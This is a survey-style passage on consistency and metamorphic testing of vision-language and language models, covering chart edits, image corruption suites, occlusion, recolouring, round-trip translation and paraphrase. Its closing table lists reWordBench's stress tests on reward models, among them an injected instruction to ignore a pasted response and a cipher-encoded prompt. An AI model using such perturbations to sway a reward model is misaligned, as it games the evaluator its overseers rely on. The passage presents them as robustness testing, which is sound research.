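The paper's abstract states that no suite of swaps can catch every label permutation, but the proof covers only swaps of one fixed pair. Four different swaps are enough to catch every permutation of six labels, A to F. An error that commutes with the swaps A–B and B–C must map each pair to itself, so it leaves B in place, and therefore A and C too. In the same way, an error that commutes with the swaps D–E and E–F must leave D, E and F in place.

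### Tests on real models

Khanbayov and Kurban built REND-EQUIV, a benchmark of computer-drawn charts of six types. Each chart comes in eight styles and with up to three edits, chosen to suit the question. The edits multiply the values, add a constant, delete the largest item, swap two labels or change the range of the axis. Changing the axis range doesn't change the answer, so it serves as an invariance test.

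They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 charts, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B on 1,500 each. These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates don't describe current systems. On 97 of the 900 charts, the 7B model was wrong even though at least six of the eight styles gave matching answers. The edits caught these steady errors at very different rates:

| Edit | Errors caught |
|---|---|
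| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add a constant | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the largest item | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 |

At least 41 of the 64 numerical errors failed both numerical edits, so they were neither pure factors nor pure offsets.

The Equivariance-Consistency Score (ECS) combines the tests into one number, the share of edits whose residual is within tolerance. At a false alarm rate of 14%, it caught 53.6% of the 97 errors, while a score based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words caught 25.8%.

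The choice of threshold matters because a model can fail a test and still score too high to be flagged. The model that reads 10% too high passes the multiplication and axis tests but fails the addition test if the added constant is large enough. Its ECS is then 2/3, so a rule that flags scores below 0.5 misses it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the share of steady errors caught from 50% to 69% on two thirds of the charts, but false alarms rose from 4.0% to 13.8%.

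In a separate comparison, Khanbayov and Kurban applied a swap and a cycle to 150 charts with six labels. The swap flagged 8 charts (5.3%) and the cycle flagged 66 (44.0%). The cycle alone flagged 60 charts and the swap alone flagged 2, so the cycle's advantage is clearly not due to chance.

They present this eightfold rise as a match for the theoretical ratio of 48 to 6. But that ratio compares the numbers of errors missed, not the rates of detection. The probability of detection is

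1 − P(C(S))

where P(C(S)) is the probability that the model's error lies in the centralizer. If all 719 label errors were equally likely, the swap would catch 93% of them and the cycle 99%. The large difference in practice must have another cause. One likely cause is that each test checks a single answer. If C is correct and the model says "D", swapping A and B changes neither label, so the model passes by saying "D" again. A cycle changes both.

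### Which assumptions held?

The theory assumes that a model misreads the original and edited charts in the same way. If that were always true, changing the axis range would never catch an error, but it caught 13 of 97 wrong answers. The rate may be higher for wrong answers in general, since these 97 were selected for staying the same across styles.

Restyling also helped more than it would have if all errors were purely systematic, so some real errors must depend on style. ECS alone ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 88% of random pairs, and combining it with agreement across styles raised this to 91%.

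The edited charts were also supposed to be as easy to read as the originals, or at least no harder. Multiplying values, swapping labels and changing the axis altered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points, but adding a constant raised it by 3.8 to 8.4 points, and deleting the largest item raised it by 6.9 to 12.5. A model fails the test if it misreads the original but correctly reads an easier edited chart, even though its error isn't systematic. Adding a constant caught 48 errors, some of which may be of this kind.

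The effectiveness of swaps also varied by model. They caught 52.5% of InternVL2-8B's steady label errors, compared with 6.5% and 28.8% for the two Qwen models. This is consistent with the theory, because detection depends on which errors a model makes, but it means a tester can't rank the edits in advance. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2011) found the opposite order for faults in classification programs, where label permutations caught the most and affine changes were among the edits that caught the fewest.

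To check the classes of error, Khanbayov and Kurban labelled 200 wrong answers by hand, without selecting them for agreement across styles. They classed 151 as affine and the other 49 as permutations. The edits caught 92.1% of the affine errors and 29.8% of the permutations. The higher rate for affine errors fits the theory, but the classification is weak evidence that real errors have these forms, because any single wrong number fits some affine error and any single wrong label fits some permutation. A stronger check would use three readings of the same bar, since two would determine α and β and the third could test them.

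The team also doubled the values in real charts, using data that another model had extracted. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers on 47.5% of 218 charts and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22.0%. These figures can't include answers that are wrong by a constant factor, because those answers still double when the values do. A few of the inconsistencies were false alarms, because the correct answer to a question such as "How many countries have the same value?" doesn't double.

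### What a lossy answer map hides

The paper doesn't work out the case where an answer map loses information, but the lemma still holds there because its proof uses no inverses. The results below follow from the lemma.

Suppose S sends every answer to a constant k. Then S(e(a)) = k and e(S(a)) = e(k), so the residual is

ρ = d(e(k), k)

The test detects only errors that change k. For example, suppose total occlusion turns the image grey and the correct answer is then "can't tell". S discards the original answer, so the test catches a model that answers "yes" for the grey image but can't catch any error in reading the original. A model that reads every chart 10% too high passes if it says "can't tell" for the grey image. So does a model that says "can't tell" about every image.

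A map that loses only some information hides fewer errors. In the pump example, a summary keeps the month of the failure but drops the day. Suppose a model reads every full date one day late but reads months correctly. For a failure on 14 March, it answers "15 March 2024" from the report and "March 2024" from the summary. Dropping the day from the first answer gives the second, so the model passes. The test catches the error only if the failure was on the last day of a month, because the model's answer from the report then falls in the next month.

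More generally, suppose the model answers the transformed inputs correctly, and on the originals it only confuses answers that S merges. Then S(e(a)) = S(a), which is also the model's answer to the transformed input, so the residual is zero. The more answers S merges, the more errors the test can miss. A suite of lossy transformations therefore also needs edits that keep the answers distinct, such as doubling the data or relabelling the categories.

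### Can algebra supply the tests?

Testers usually choose metamorphic relations by hand, using their knowledge of what a program should do. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving these relations from an operator algebra, which describes the operations that act on a program's inputs and outputs and how those operations combine.

An expert first sorts the operations into eight kinds: symmetries, order relations, self-adjoint operators, time reversals, limits, the shapes of solution curves, comparisons between methods, and rules for rewriting expressions. The procedure then finds the properties that each kind preserves, turns each property into a relation that a program can check, groups equivalent relations, and collects the groups. For example, if a program classifies three-dimensional shapes, the test for rotational symmetry rotates a shape and checks that the output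 stays the same to within 0.0001.

Li and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every relation it can derive from a single kind of operation, which they concede is true by construction. It doesn't find every relation one can state in the algebra. For example, it misses the fact that inserting two groups of control rods into a nuclear reactor together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The choice of the eight kinds of operation also rests on experience, so the method still relies on human judgement at the start.

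Some blind spots are predictable from the algebra before a test runs. A scaling relation requires the output to double when the inputs double, so it can't detect a fault that preserves this property. For instance, replacing (x + y)/2 with (x − y)/2 gives wrong results that still double. Li and colleagues tested scaling relations on 44 artificial faults in six small programs and caught only two, both in a program that computes a hypotenuse. They say both faults were caught because they broke the scaling property, but this can't be right for the one they describe as always returning zero, since twice zero is zero.

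Derived relations have not yet proved better at finding faults than relations chosen with expert guidance. On four billing programs, derived relations caught 51 of 120 artificial faults, and relations from METRIC+, a method based on categories chosen by experts, caught 53. Both sets caught 50 of the same faults. On small mathematical programs, relations found by an evolutionary search caught 37 of 52 faults, compared with 26 for the derived ones. The search took about 30 minutes of computing per program, while deriving the relations took about an hour of human work, some of which testers can reuse for similar programs.

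Like invariance tests, algebraic tests miss errors that a model makes consistently. Li and colleagues put a sign error into a shape classifier in five ways, and none of the derived relations detected it, nor did relations written by GPT-4 or taken from earlier research. Rotating a shape doesn't change its correct label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong label before and after rotation still passes.

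NOETHER can't yet remove the need to choose answer maps for language models. Li and colleagues exclude agents based on these models from its scope, and it can't derive relations that take the form of a commuting square, as naturality does. Testers still have to choose edits by hand, but they can compare the edits' centralizers to avoid adding a test that misses the same errors as the others.

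## What do image test suites find under compression, occlusion and recolouring?

Image test suites alter pictures in known ways and check whether vision-language models still answer questions about them correctly. The drop in accuracy often doesn't match the amount of information lost. Heavy JPEG compression can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged, while turning a picture upside down, which loses no information, can lower it by ten percentage points.

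Both results come from *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026). The suite applies 42 transformations at three severities each and another seven, such as mirroring and conversion to grey, that are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and based their main comparison on the nine that answer without extended reasoning. The questions came from MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding (869 questions), and MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge with ten options per question (532 questions).

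The researchers also tested the models without the images, to measure how much they relied on them. Visual gain is a model's accuracy with the intact image minus its accuracy without the image. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the models have much less accuracy to lose when images in MMMU-Pro are damaged. The relative corruption error is the accuracy drop caused by the damage divided by the visual gain, which gives the share of the image's benefit that the damage removes.

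Relative corruption error is unstable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of only 7.1 points, so its average relative corruption error of −6.8% means it scored about half a point higher on damaged images, a difference of fewer than three questions.

### Compression and resampling

The table shows how many points of accuracy two families of models lost on MMBench, on average, at low, medium and high severity:

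| Transformation | Settings | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 80, 50, 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Pixelation | scale 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 6.1 | 0.6, 1.6, 13.0 |
| Glass blur | blur width 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Elastic warping | strength 30, 80, 180 | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Upsampling | scale 1.5, 3, 6 | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |

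Even at JPEG quality 20, only 0.8% to 4.3% of answers went from right to wrong. Gemma-3-12B had the highest rate, and it changed its answers far more often in the physics tests of Jung and colleagues, although their count was stricter. The effect of JPEG compression can therefore vary widely between tests.

Compression can also change which model scores best. When Feng and colleagues saved the images in their depth test at several JPEG quality settings of 70 and above, where people barely see the damage, the ranking of the models changed considerably. On MME, a broader test, only one pair among nine models swapped places.

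Zhang and colleagues compressed more than a million images with 11 methods and tested nine open models on seven tasks. Performance broke down below about 0.1 bits per pixel, or about 12 kilobytes for a one-megapixel photo. Larger models did not consistently lose less performance than smaller ones in the same family.

The type of compression determined which tasks the model did worse on. StableCodec, a generative method, fills in plausible detail when it reconstructs an image. ELIC, another method based on neural networks, aims to reproduce the original pixels. Averaged over the file sizes tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a general test fell by 4.5 points with StableCodec, 4.0 with ELIC and 18.0 with JPEG. On a text-reading test scored out of 1,000, it fell by 662 points with StableCodec, 87 with ELIC and 335 with JPEG. A generative method can evidently preserve the general content of a scene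 while replacing the letters on a sign. *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* (2025) likewise found that compression damages different levels of image features unevenly, so its effect depends on which features a task needs.

Low resolution tends to lower scores more than JPEG compression does. In *SpaceDG*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 1,102 questions about distances, sizes and positions in indoor scenes. They rendered each scene from a three-dimensional reconstruction, once cleanly and once with each of nine kinds of damage, so they knew the layout had not changed. GPT-5.4 scored 50.3 on clean images, 48.2 after JPEG compression and 42.8 at low resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.1, 60.4 and 53.1. GPT-5.4 scored 35.1 without any image, so low resolution removed about half of its gain from seeing the image, and JPEG compression removed about a seventh.

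People lost more points than these models did. Their score fell from 80.4 on clean images to an average of 59.5 on damaged ones, so the damage went well beyond what people tolerate. After training on similar scenes, including damaged ones, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 66.1 on the damaged images, so they still held evidence that people missed. The training also raised the model's score on clean images, from 49.1 to 73.2, and the model lost about as many points to damage as before (7.1, compared with 7.0). Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a marked improvement in robustness.

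Upsampling caused the largest drop in VLM-RobustBench and is also the hardest transformation to interpret. At the highest setting, it lowered the nine models' scores by 26 to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to artefacts from interpolation, the calculation of new pixels, but they specify the operation only by its scale factors, so it is unclear whether each picture was only enlarged or also cropped back to its original size. Enlarging alone loses essentially no information, so the whole drop would come from the model or the software that prepares its images. With cropping, a factor of 6 would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene and remove many of the answers, so the drop would mostly reflect lost information.

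### Does harm grow steadily with severity?

On average, models lose more accuracy as the transformations become more severe. Across the 42 graded transformations, the mean accuracy drop on MMBench rose from 0.7 points at low severity to 1.9 at medium and 4.6 at high. For a single model and transformation, however, the drop is often larger at one severity than at the next one up. Saxena and colleagues found this in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

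They argue that these violations reflect real model behaviour, because they fixed all the random choices and the models answered deterministically. But the results still depend on which questions were sampled. At medium severity on MMMU-Pro, 3.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.3% from wrong to right, so a measured drop has a standard error of about one point. The average drop grew by only 0.5 points from low to medium severity and 0.8 from medium to high, so a different set of questions would often have put the severities in a different order.

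Glass blur is a more convincing exception, because the mildest setting did the most harm in both families in the table. The severity scale may be the reason. The standard version of this corruption blurs the image, swaps neighbouring pixels at random and blurs the image again. The suite's settings increase only the width of the blur, and a wider second blur partly smooths over the swapped pixels. The "severe" version may therefore be easier to read, which is another reason to plot results against measured damage rather than the setting.

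Some models also give the same answers under compression up to a threshold. Chen and colleagues estimated the level of distortion at which each model could first tell a distorted image from the original, then compressed images to that level. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed none of their answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's threshold was so high that its images were visibly blocky, and it changed 16% of its answers on average. Damage that a model fails to detect can therefore still change its answers.

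### Compressing the model instead of the image

Engineers also compress models to fit them on phones and other small devices. One method, quantisation, stores each of the model's internal numbers with fewer bits. This changes the model f rather than the input x, so the tester compares two models on the same image instead of one model on two images. Model compression and image compression can interact if a compressed model copes less well with damaged images.

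Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, used a Gaussian blur of width 2 to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B, quantised to 4 bits, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. On 100 images that both models got right before blurring, each lost 3 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 7). The experiment found no difference between the models, but it was too small to rule one out.

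Erol then ran the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on the same images. It scored 97% both before and after the blur, and Erol concludes that quantisation had made the model more sensitive by 3 points. The comparison is unfair because the 4-bit model had answered all of these images correctly before the blur, so its score could not rise. The 16-bit model had got three of them wrong, so gains on those could offset losses elsewhere. A fair test would use images chosen without regard to either model's answers, run both versions on the clean and blurred copies, and compare losses and gains separately.

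### Occlusion when the answer may still be visible

Covering part of a picture can leave the answer visible, hide it but leave enough clues to infer it, or remove it completely. General suites rarely record which of these happens. VLM-RobustBench covers random areas, a grid of squares or the centre of the image, without checking where the relevant object is. At its strongest setting, covering the centre lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's MMBench score by 5.7 points and Molmo2-4B's by 9.0. These drops combine failures to read what was still visible with wrong answers to questions that nobody could have answered from the covered image. Fixed masks have a similar problem. Lan and colleagues always blacked out the top half of the image first and then the bottom left quarter, so the effect depends on where photographers tend to place their subjects.

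Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, remove parts of scientific figures step by step. Their suite applies blur, reduced contrast, rotation and central cropping at four severities each. It also cuts away growing portions of the image from the top, bottom, left or right. They tested seven models on chemistry and mathematics questions. On the chemistry questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science problems, the average accuracies were:

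| Model | Intact | Blur, contrast, rotation, central crop | Cut from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7% | 73.7% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 46.9% |

InternVL2.5-8B lost only about one point of accuracy under changes such as blur and rotation, but lost half its accuracy when the suite cropped the figures from one side. Resistance to blur or rotation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform when part of a figure is missing. ChemVLM-8B, a model specialised in chemistry, had no clear advantage.

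Some results suggest a problem in the experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 and LLaVA-NeXT-7B did better with part of the figure missing than with the whole figure. On a second chemistry test, drawn from Indian entrance exams, Claude Opus 4.7 got every question wrong with intact images but 13.6% right with cut ones. Cutting an image adds no information, so something else probably lowered the intact scores, such as the way the software extracted the chosen option. Rehman and Shafique reject this explanation, partly because the zero recurred when they repeated the test, but they used the same prompts and extraction software, so a fault in either would have recurred too.

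They also report that accuracy sometimes rose at intermediate cuts, and suggest that the missing parts had been distracting. Chance is a simpler explanation for the rises on the exam questions. All seven scores on intact inputs are multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the test had only 46 questions, so each one moves the score by more than two percentage points.

The test itself causes many of the failures. In some questions the answer options are part of the image, and cutting the image removes their labels, so a model can work out the chemistry correctly and still have no basis for choosing a letter. Rehman and Shafique attribute 3,400 of about 26,000 failures to missing option labels and another 1,100 to missing context.

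BRUCE sums up the damage in an index that averages five components, including the loss of accuracy and the size of the cut. A cut of 60% therefore adds 0.6/5 = 0.12 to the index whatever the model answers, which makes the index misleading as a warning sign for a single image. In one example the index rose from 0 to 0.15 while the model's answer stayed correct, and the paper presents this as an early warning of failure. Including the size of the cut may not affect the rankings much, because the index correlates strongly with a version that leaves it out.

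### Occlusion when the answer must be inferred

Some suites deliberately hide part of the image but leave enough clues to work out the answer. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures of objects in a regular pattern, such as bottle caps in rows. A black box covers some of the objects, and the model must count all of them, assuming that the pattern continues behind the box. The suite has 924 photos and 1,250 simple drawings, each with and without the box. The pattern determines the total, so the box doesn't change the right answer, and it is fair to expect the model to give the same answer for both versions.

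The error for a true count y and an answer ŷ is

100 · |y − ŷ| / (y + ŷ)

averaged over all images. The results for the photos were:

| Model | Without the box | With the box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% |

On 100 of the covered photos, people had an error of 3.8%. Most of the gap between the models and people has nothing to do with occlusion. The uncovered versions show that these models, now two generations old, were already bad at counting objects in full view. Someone who tested only covered images would have attributed the whole gap to the box. Pothiraj and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts separately for the covered and uncovered images, so the two sets of results aren't perfectly comparable.

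GPT-4o's small increase doesn't show that it inferred the hidden objects either. The photos contained about 61 objects on average, of which the box hid 14. A model that counted the 47 visible objects perfectly and ignored the rest would have an error of roughly 14/(61 + 47), or 13%, slightly better than GPT-4o's. On a subset of the photos, a specialised counting program that detects only visible objects had an error of 10.3%, lower than that of all four models. On the drawings, ignoring the hidden objects would give an error of about 16%, but GPT-4o's was 9.7%, so it must have inferred some of them.

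*Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) argues that continuing a visible pattern to count hidden objects doesn't work in natural scenes where the objects lie irregularly. If a box covers part of a heap of coins, the visible coins don't determine the total. By the averaging rule, the ideal response is a range of possible totals with a probability for each, and a test that accepts only the true count would penalise that response.

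In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) test inference about partly hidden objects in ordinary scenes. Their suite, O-Bench, has 4,588 questions about 1,365 images. They made each image by pasting a generated object, such as a sailboat, into a photo so that it covered part of an object that had been fully visible. They therefore know exactly what is hidden. Some questions ask which description fits the whole of a partly hidden object, with options that differ mainly in the hidden part. Others ask whether an object is partly hidden, so covering it changes the right answer from "no" to "yes", which is unusual among image suites.

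O-Bench tested 22 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell well short of three human volunteers, and many models did no better than chance at saying whether something was partly hidden. Models tended to deny that an object was covered unless the evidence was overwhelming, and they described hidden parts less accurately as more of the object disappeared. Neither larger models nor extended reasoning closed the gap with humans. O-Bench doesn't measure consistency, because its questions cover only the edited images. Since the original photos exist, a tester could ask about both versions and, as in CAPTURe, separate the effect of the occlusion from other errors.

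### Recolouring

In *COLORBENCH*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep giving the right answer when colours change. They started with 493 images and chose questions whose answers don't depend on colour. For each image, they recoloured the whole image, the object the question is about, and the largest area unrelated to the question, each in a separate version. They shifted the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gave nine altered versions per image. People removed images with unnatural or barely visible changes. A model gets credit for an image only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine altered versions.

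The results for 32 models ranged widely:

| Model | Right on all ten versions |
|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 84.6% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |

Larger models generally did better, though GPT-4o was a striking exception. The score combines accuracy with consistency. GPT-4o would get 46.2% if it were right on 46.2% of the original images and recolouring never changed an answer. It would get the same score if it were right on 92.6% of all versions and its errors fell at random, because the chance of getting all ten versions of an image right would be 0.926¹⁰, or about 0.46. Recolouring does no harm in the first case and may do none in the second, since the model might make just as many errors if it saw the original ten times. Telling these cases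 apart requires the accuracy on the originals and repeated runs on unchanged images.

When Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its score rose to 69.9%, and they suggest that reasoning made it more confident in correct answers. But if errors were random, an increase in ordinary accuracy from 92.6% to 96.5% would be enough to produce that rise. In VLM-RobustBench, reasoning did not make Qwen3-VL-8B more robust. Its MMBench score fell by an average of about 2.5 points when it answered directly and 3.2 when it reasoned step by step.

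As shown earlier, the four hue shifts form a group if we ignore rounding errors, so ColorBench tests colour changes that are almost perfectly reversible and provides little evidence about lossy ones. Liang and colleagues did convert images to grey, but only for their other questions, which are about colour. Accuracy fell on most of those tasks, as it should when the colour needed to answer is removed. Most models did better with grey images on optical illusions and camouflaged animals, where colour can mislead.

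VLM-RobustBench includes greyscale among its all-or-nothing changes. On MMBench, converting the images to grey lowered the models' scores by 3.2 points on average. Swapping the colour channels, which loses no information, also lowered them by 3.2 points. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, loses no information either, but lowered them by 10.1 points. Unfamiliar colours seem to lower these models' scores more than missing colours do. The figures are only a rough guide, though, because the suite doesn't exclude questions about colour, so a model that correctly describes the new colour of a car in an inverted photo is marked wrong.

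### Single changes and fixed answers

Nearly all these suites apply one transformation at a time, although photos in everyday use have often been through several. Sui and colleagues explain in Bench-C that mixed damage may be closer to real use but makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

The results for single changes don't limit how much harm a combination can do. As with the summaries and their translations, the sum of the failure rates is an upper limit for the combination only if the tester measures the second change on the output of the first. The suites measure JPEG compression on clean images, and it may do much more harm to an image that has already lost detail through shrinking.

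Tests occasionally combine changes. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) blurs images slightly at a low severity, blurs them more and adds noise at a higher one, and also reduces the contrast at the highest. But the number of changes and the strength of each increase together, so the results can't show whether the combination does more harm than its parts. To find out, a tester would have to keep the strengths fixed and test each change alone, each change on the output of the one before, and the whole sequence.

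Most of the suites also keep the same correct answer after altering an image, whether or not the alteration should change it. ColorBench justifies this by its choice of questions, CAPTURe by its choice of patterns, and SpaceDG by keeping the scene fixed. VLM-RobustBench keeps the original answer key even when it mirrors an image, so a model that correctly tells left from right in the mirrored image is marked wrong. Mirroring lowered the models' scores on MMBench by 6.9 points, but an unknown part of that drop comes from errors in the key and would disappear if the key were corrected for mirroring.

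No such map exists when a cut removes the molecule that a question is about. The model should then say that the molecule is missing, but BRUCE accepts only one of the original options. A model that reports the missing molecule scores no better than one that invents it and guesses wrong, and worse than one that guesses right.

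## What do text suites find under rewording and round-trip translation?

Text suites usually require the same answer after a rewording because the meaning is supposed to be unchanged. This is fair only if the suite's method of rewording preserves the meaning. Round-trip translation is an easy and popular method, but the information it loses varies with the language and the translation program.

### What a round trip removes

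Which details a round trip removes depends on the pivot language (the one in the middle), as with the Finnish pronoun. Japanese nouns usually look the same in the singular and the plural, so "check the valves" may come back as "check the valve". In Spanish, *su* can mean "his", "her" or "their", so "his report" may come back as "her report". A question about the number of valves is therefore safer with Spanish as the pivot than with Japanese. Translation can also add details. German has different words for a male and a female friend, so a translator who reads "my friend" has to guess the friend's gender, and that guess may come back as "he" in the next sentence.

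Style and unusual wording tend to disappear too. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) used this in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* to study which features of AI-written text come from word choice rather than content. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and translated every sentence into Japanese and back with the translation model NLLB-200.

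For almost all of the nine strongest models, round-trip translation produced text with fewer word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection. The text usually also contained fewer verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it", and fewer inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. Phrases like "the job you hate" more often included "that", as in "the job that you hate". The changes were smaller in essays than in chats and coding sessions. Round-trip translation therefore tends to make wording more ordinary, which could make a text easier for a model to process even as it loses details.

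Clark and colleagues treat the content as unchanged. That is a reasonable approximation for counting grammatical features across thousands of sentences, but in a consistency test each text must still contain the answer. They also translated each sentence separately, so the translator lacked the context that shows, for example, who "she" is.

In checks with other settings, the result varied considerably with the translation model and the pivot language. With NLLB-200, 2.4% of sentences came back from Japanese as more than one sentence, compared with 0.8% from Russian. With TranslateGemma, the figures were 14.1% for Japanese and 3.0% for Russian.

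The result also varies by chance if the translator samples its words. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) translated texts into Spanish and back five times in a row, and tried again, up to ten times, if a similarity score between the original and the result fell below 0.7. Because "round trip through Spanish" can describe many different transformations, a tester has to report the translator, the languages, the number of rounds and any filter, and keep the texts that came back.

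### Half a million metamorphic tests

Round-trip translation is one of the 36 relations in a large experiment by Cho and colleagues, who chose them from 191 they had found in 44 earlier papers. They tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, so the error rates are out of date, but the experiment still shows how the method behaves. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, and identified how two things in a text are related.

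The following changes, which should all leave the answer the same, each went through about 23,000 to 24,000 tests across the four tasks:

| Change to the input | Tests with a violation |
|---|---|
| Different capitalisation | 10% |
| Extra spaces | 12% |
| Round-trip translation | 16% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Synonyms | 19% |
| Typing errors | 21% |

Adding extra spaces removes no information, but it led to violations in 12% of tests. Round-trip translation led to violations in 16%, and most of these may have nothing to do with lost meaning. Across all relations tested, GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes at 21%. Rates varied more by task, from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for naming relations.

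*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) reports that about 40% of the hand-checked violations were false alarms, though the share ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Faulty rewording was the most common cause, as when a spelling change turned "capital" into "apitpul". In the questions about a passage, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity measure didn't match "unknown" with a longer answer that meant the same thing.

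The hand-checked sample can't establish what share of all violations were real, because the team drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. A relation that rarely failed therefore counted as much as one that failed thousands of times. If 60% of all violations were real, the rate of real faults would be about 11% instead of 18%.

Repeating tests filters out random changes in a model's answers, but it leaves in many false alarms caused by faulty rewording. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 violated tests nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in no more than half of them, so much of what a single run finds is random variation in the model's answers. But among false alarms caused by faulty rewording, 46% failed every time, compared with 21% of real faults. When a rewording changes the question, the correct answer may change too, so a good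 model can fail the test on every run.

The data also came with answer keys, which show how many errors the relations missed. The answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the relation caught only about 10 of those 37 percentage points. For round-trip translation it caught 6 of 31. A model that misunderstands a passage often misunderstands the translated version in the same way. The true error rates are lower, because a key that lists only one relationship between two people marks other correct answers as wrong. In another 11% of tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right. When these failures are real, they are errors on the changed input, which a key for the original input can't reveal.

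The team's tool, LLMORPH, automates the procedure. The user supplies unlabelled texts, a task and a choice of relations, and the tool lists the pairs of inputs whose outputs violate a relation. In one example, the question is what features glaciers form, and the only information in the text is that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to use only the text and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but after the tool inserted extra spaces, it answered "cirque". The second answer is true, since glaciers carve cirques, but the text doesn't support it.

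### Paraphrased benchmarks

Paraphrase studies that use multiple-choice questions don't have to compare free-text answers, but they still depend on the quality of the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They left the answer options unchanged and tested 34 models, from the small Bloom-560M to Mistral Large. Scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the models' rankings stayed fairly stable.

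A stable ranking is weak evidence here, because the models' average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 24% to 87%. A loss of a few points can't reorder models that far apart. Four of the weakest models also matched one another's accuracy on each of the six benchmarks, scoring between 22% and 27%, which suggests that they chose the same option every time. Such a model is consistent without being accurate, and paraphrasing can't lower its score or move it from the bottom of the ranking. Including it therefore makes both the scores and the ranking look more robust.

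Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two small models on about 300 easy and 300 harder school science questions. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased, so that no model benefited from its own style:

| Model | Questions | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harder | 89% | 83% |
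| Mistral-7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | Harder | 75% | 69% |

These losses have at least three possible explanations. The models may handle unfamiliar wording badly. They may have seen the original questions in training and remembered the answers, in which case the original scores are too high and the paraphrased scores are closer to the truth. Or the paraphrases may have changed the questions. The automatic checks covered only whether a paraphrase was non-empty, different from the original and long enough, and Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that added or omitted information. If paraphrasing also lowers accuracy on newly written questions that no model can have seen, memory can't be the whole explanation.

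### Reward models

Inconsistency does more damage in a reward model, which scores another model's answers. Developers use the scores to train that model or to pick the best of several answers. Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that ranked near the top of RewardBench in early 2025. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model is right if it scores the better response higher.

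Their own suite, reWordBench, applies 28 transformations to these items:

| Kind | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Ten quotation marks on each side; spaces around punctuation; an invented web address or Twitter handle; a repeated empty phrase; the better response pasted into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it; the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter |
| Everyday noise | Paraphrase; round trips through Spanish; text that software reads aloud and transcribes; look-alike characters from other alphabets; typing errors; a deleted word |
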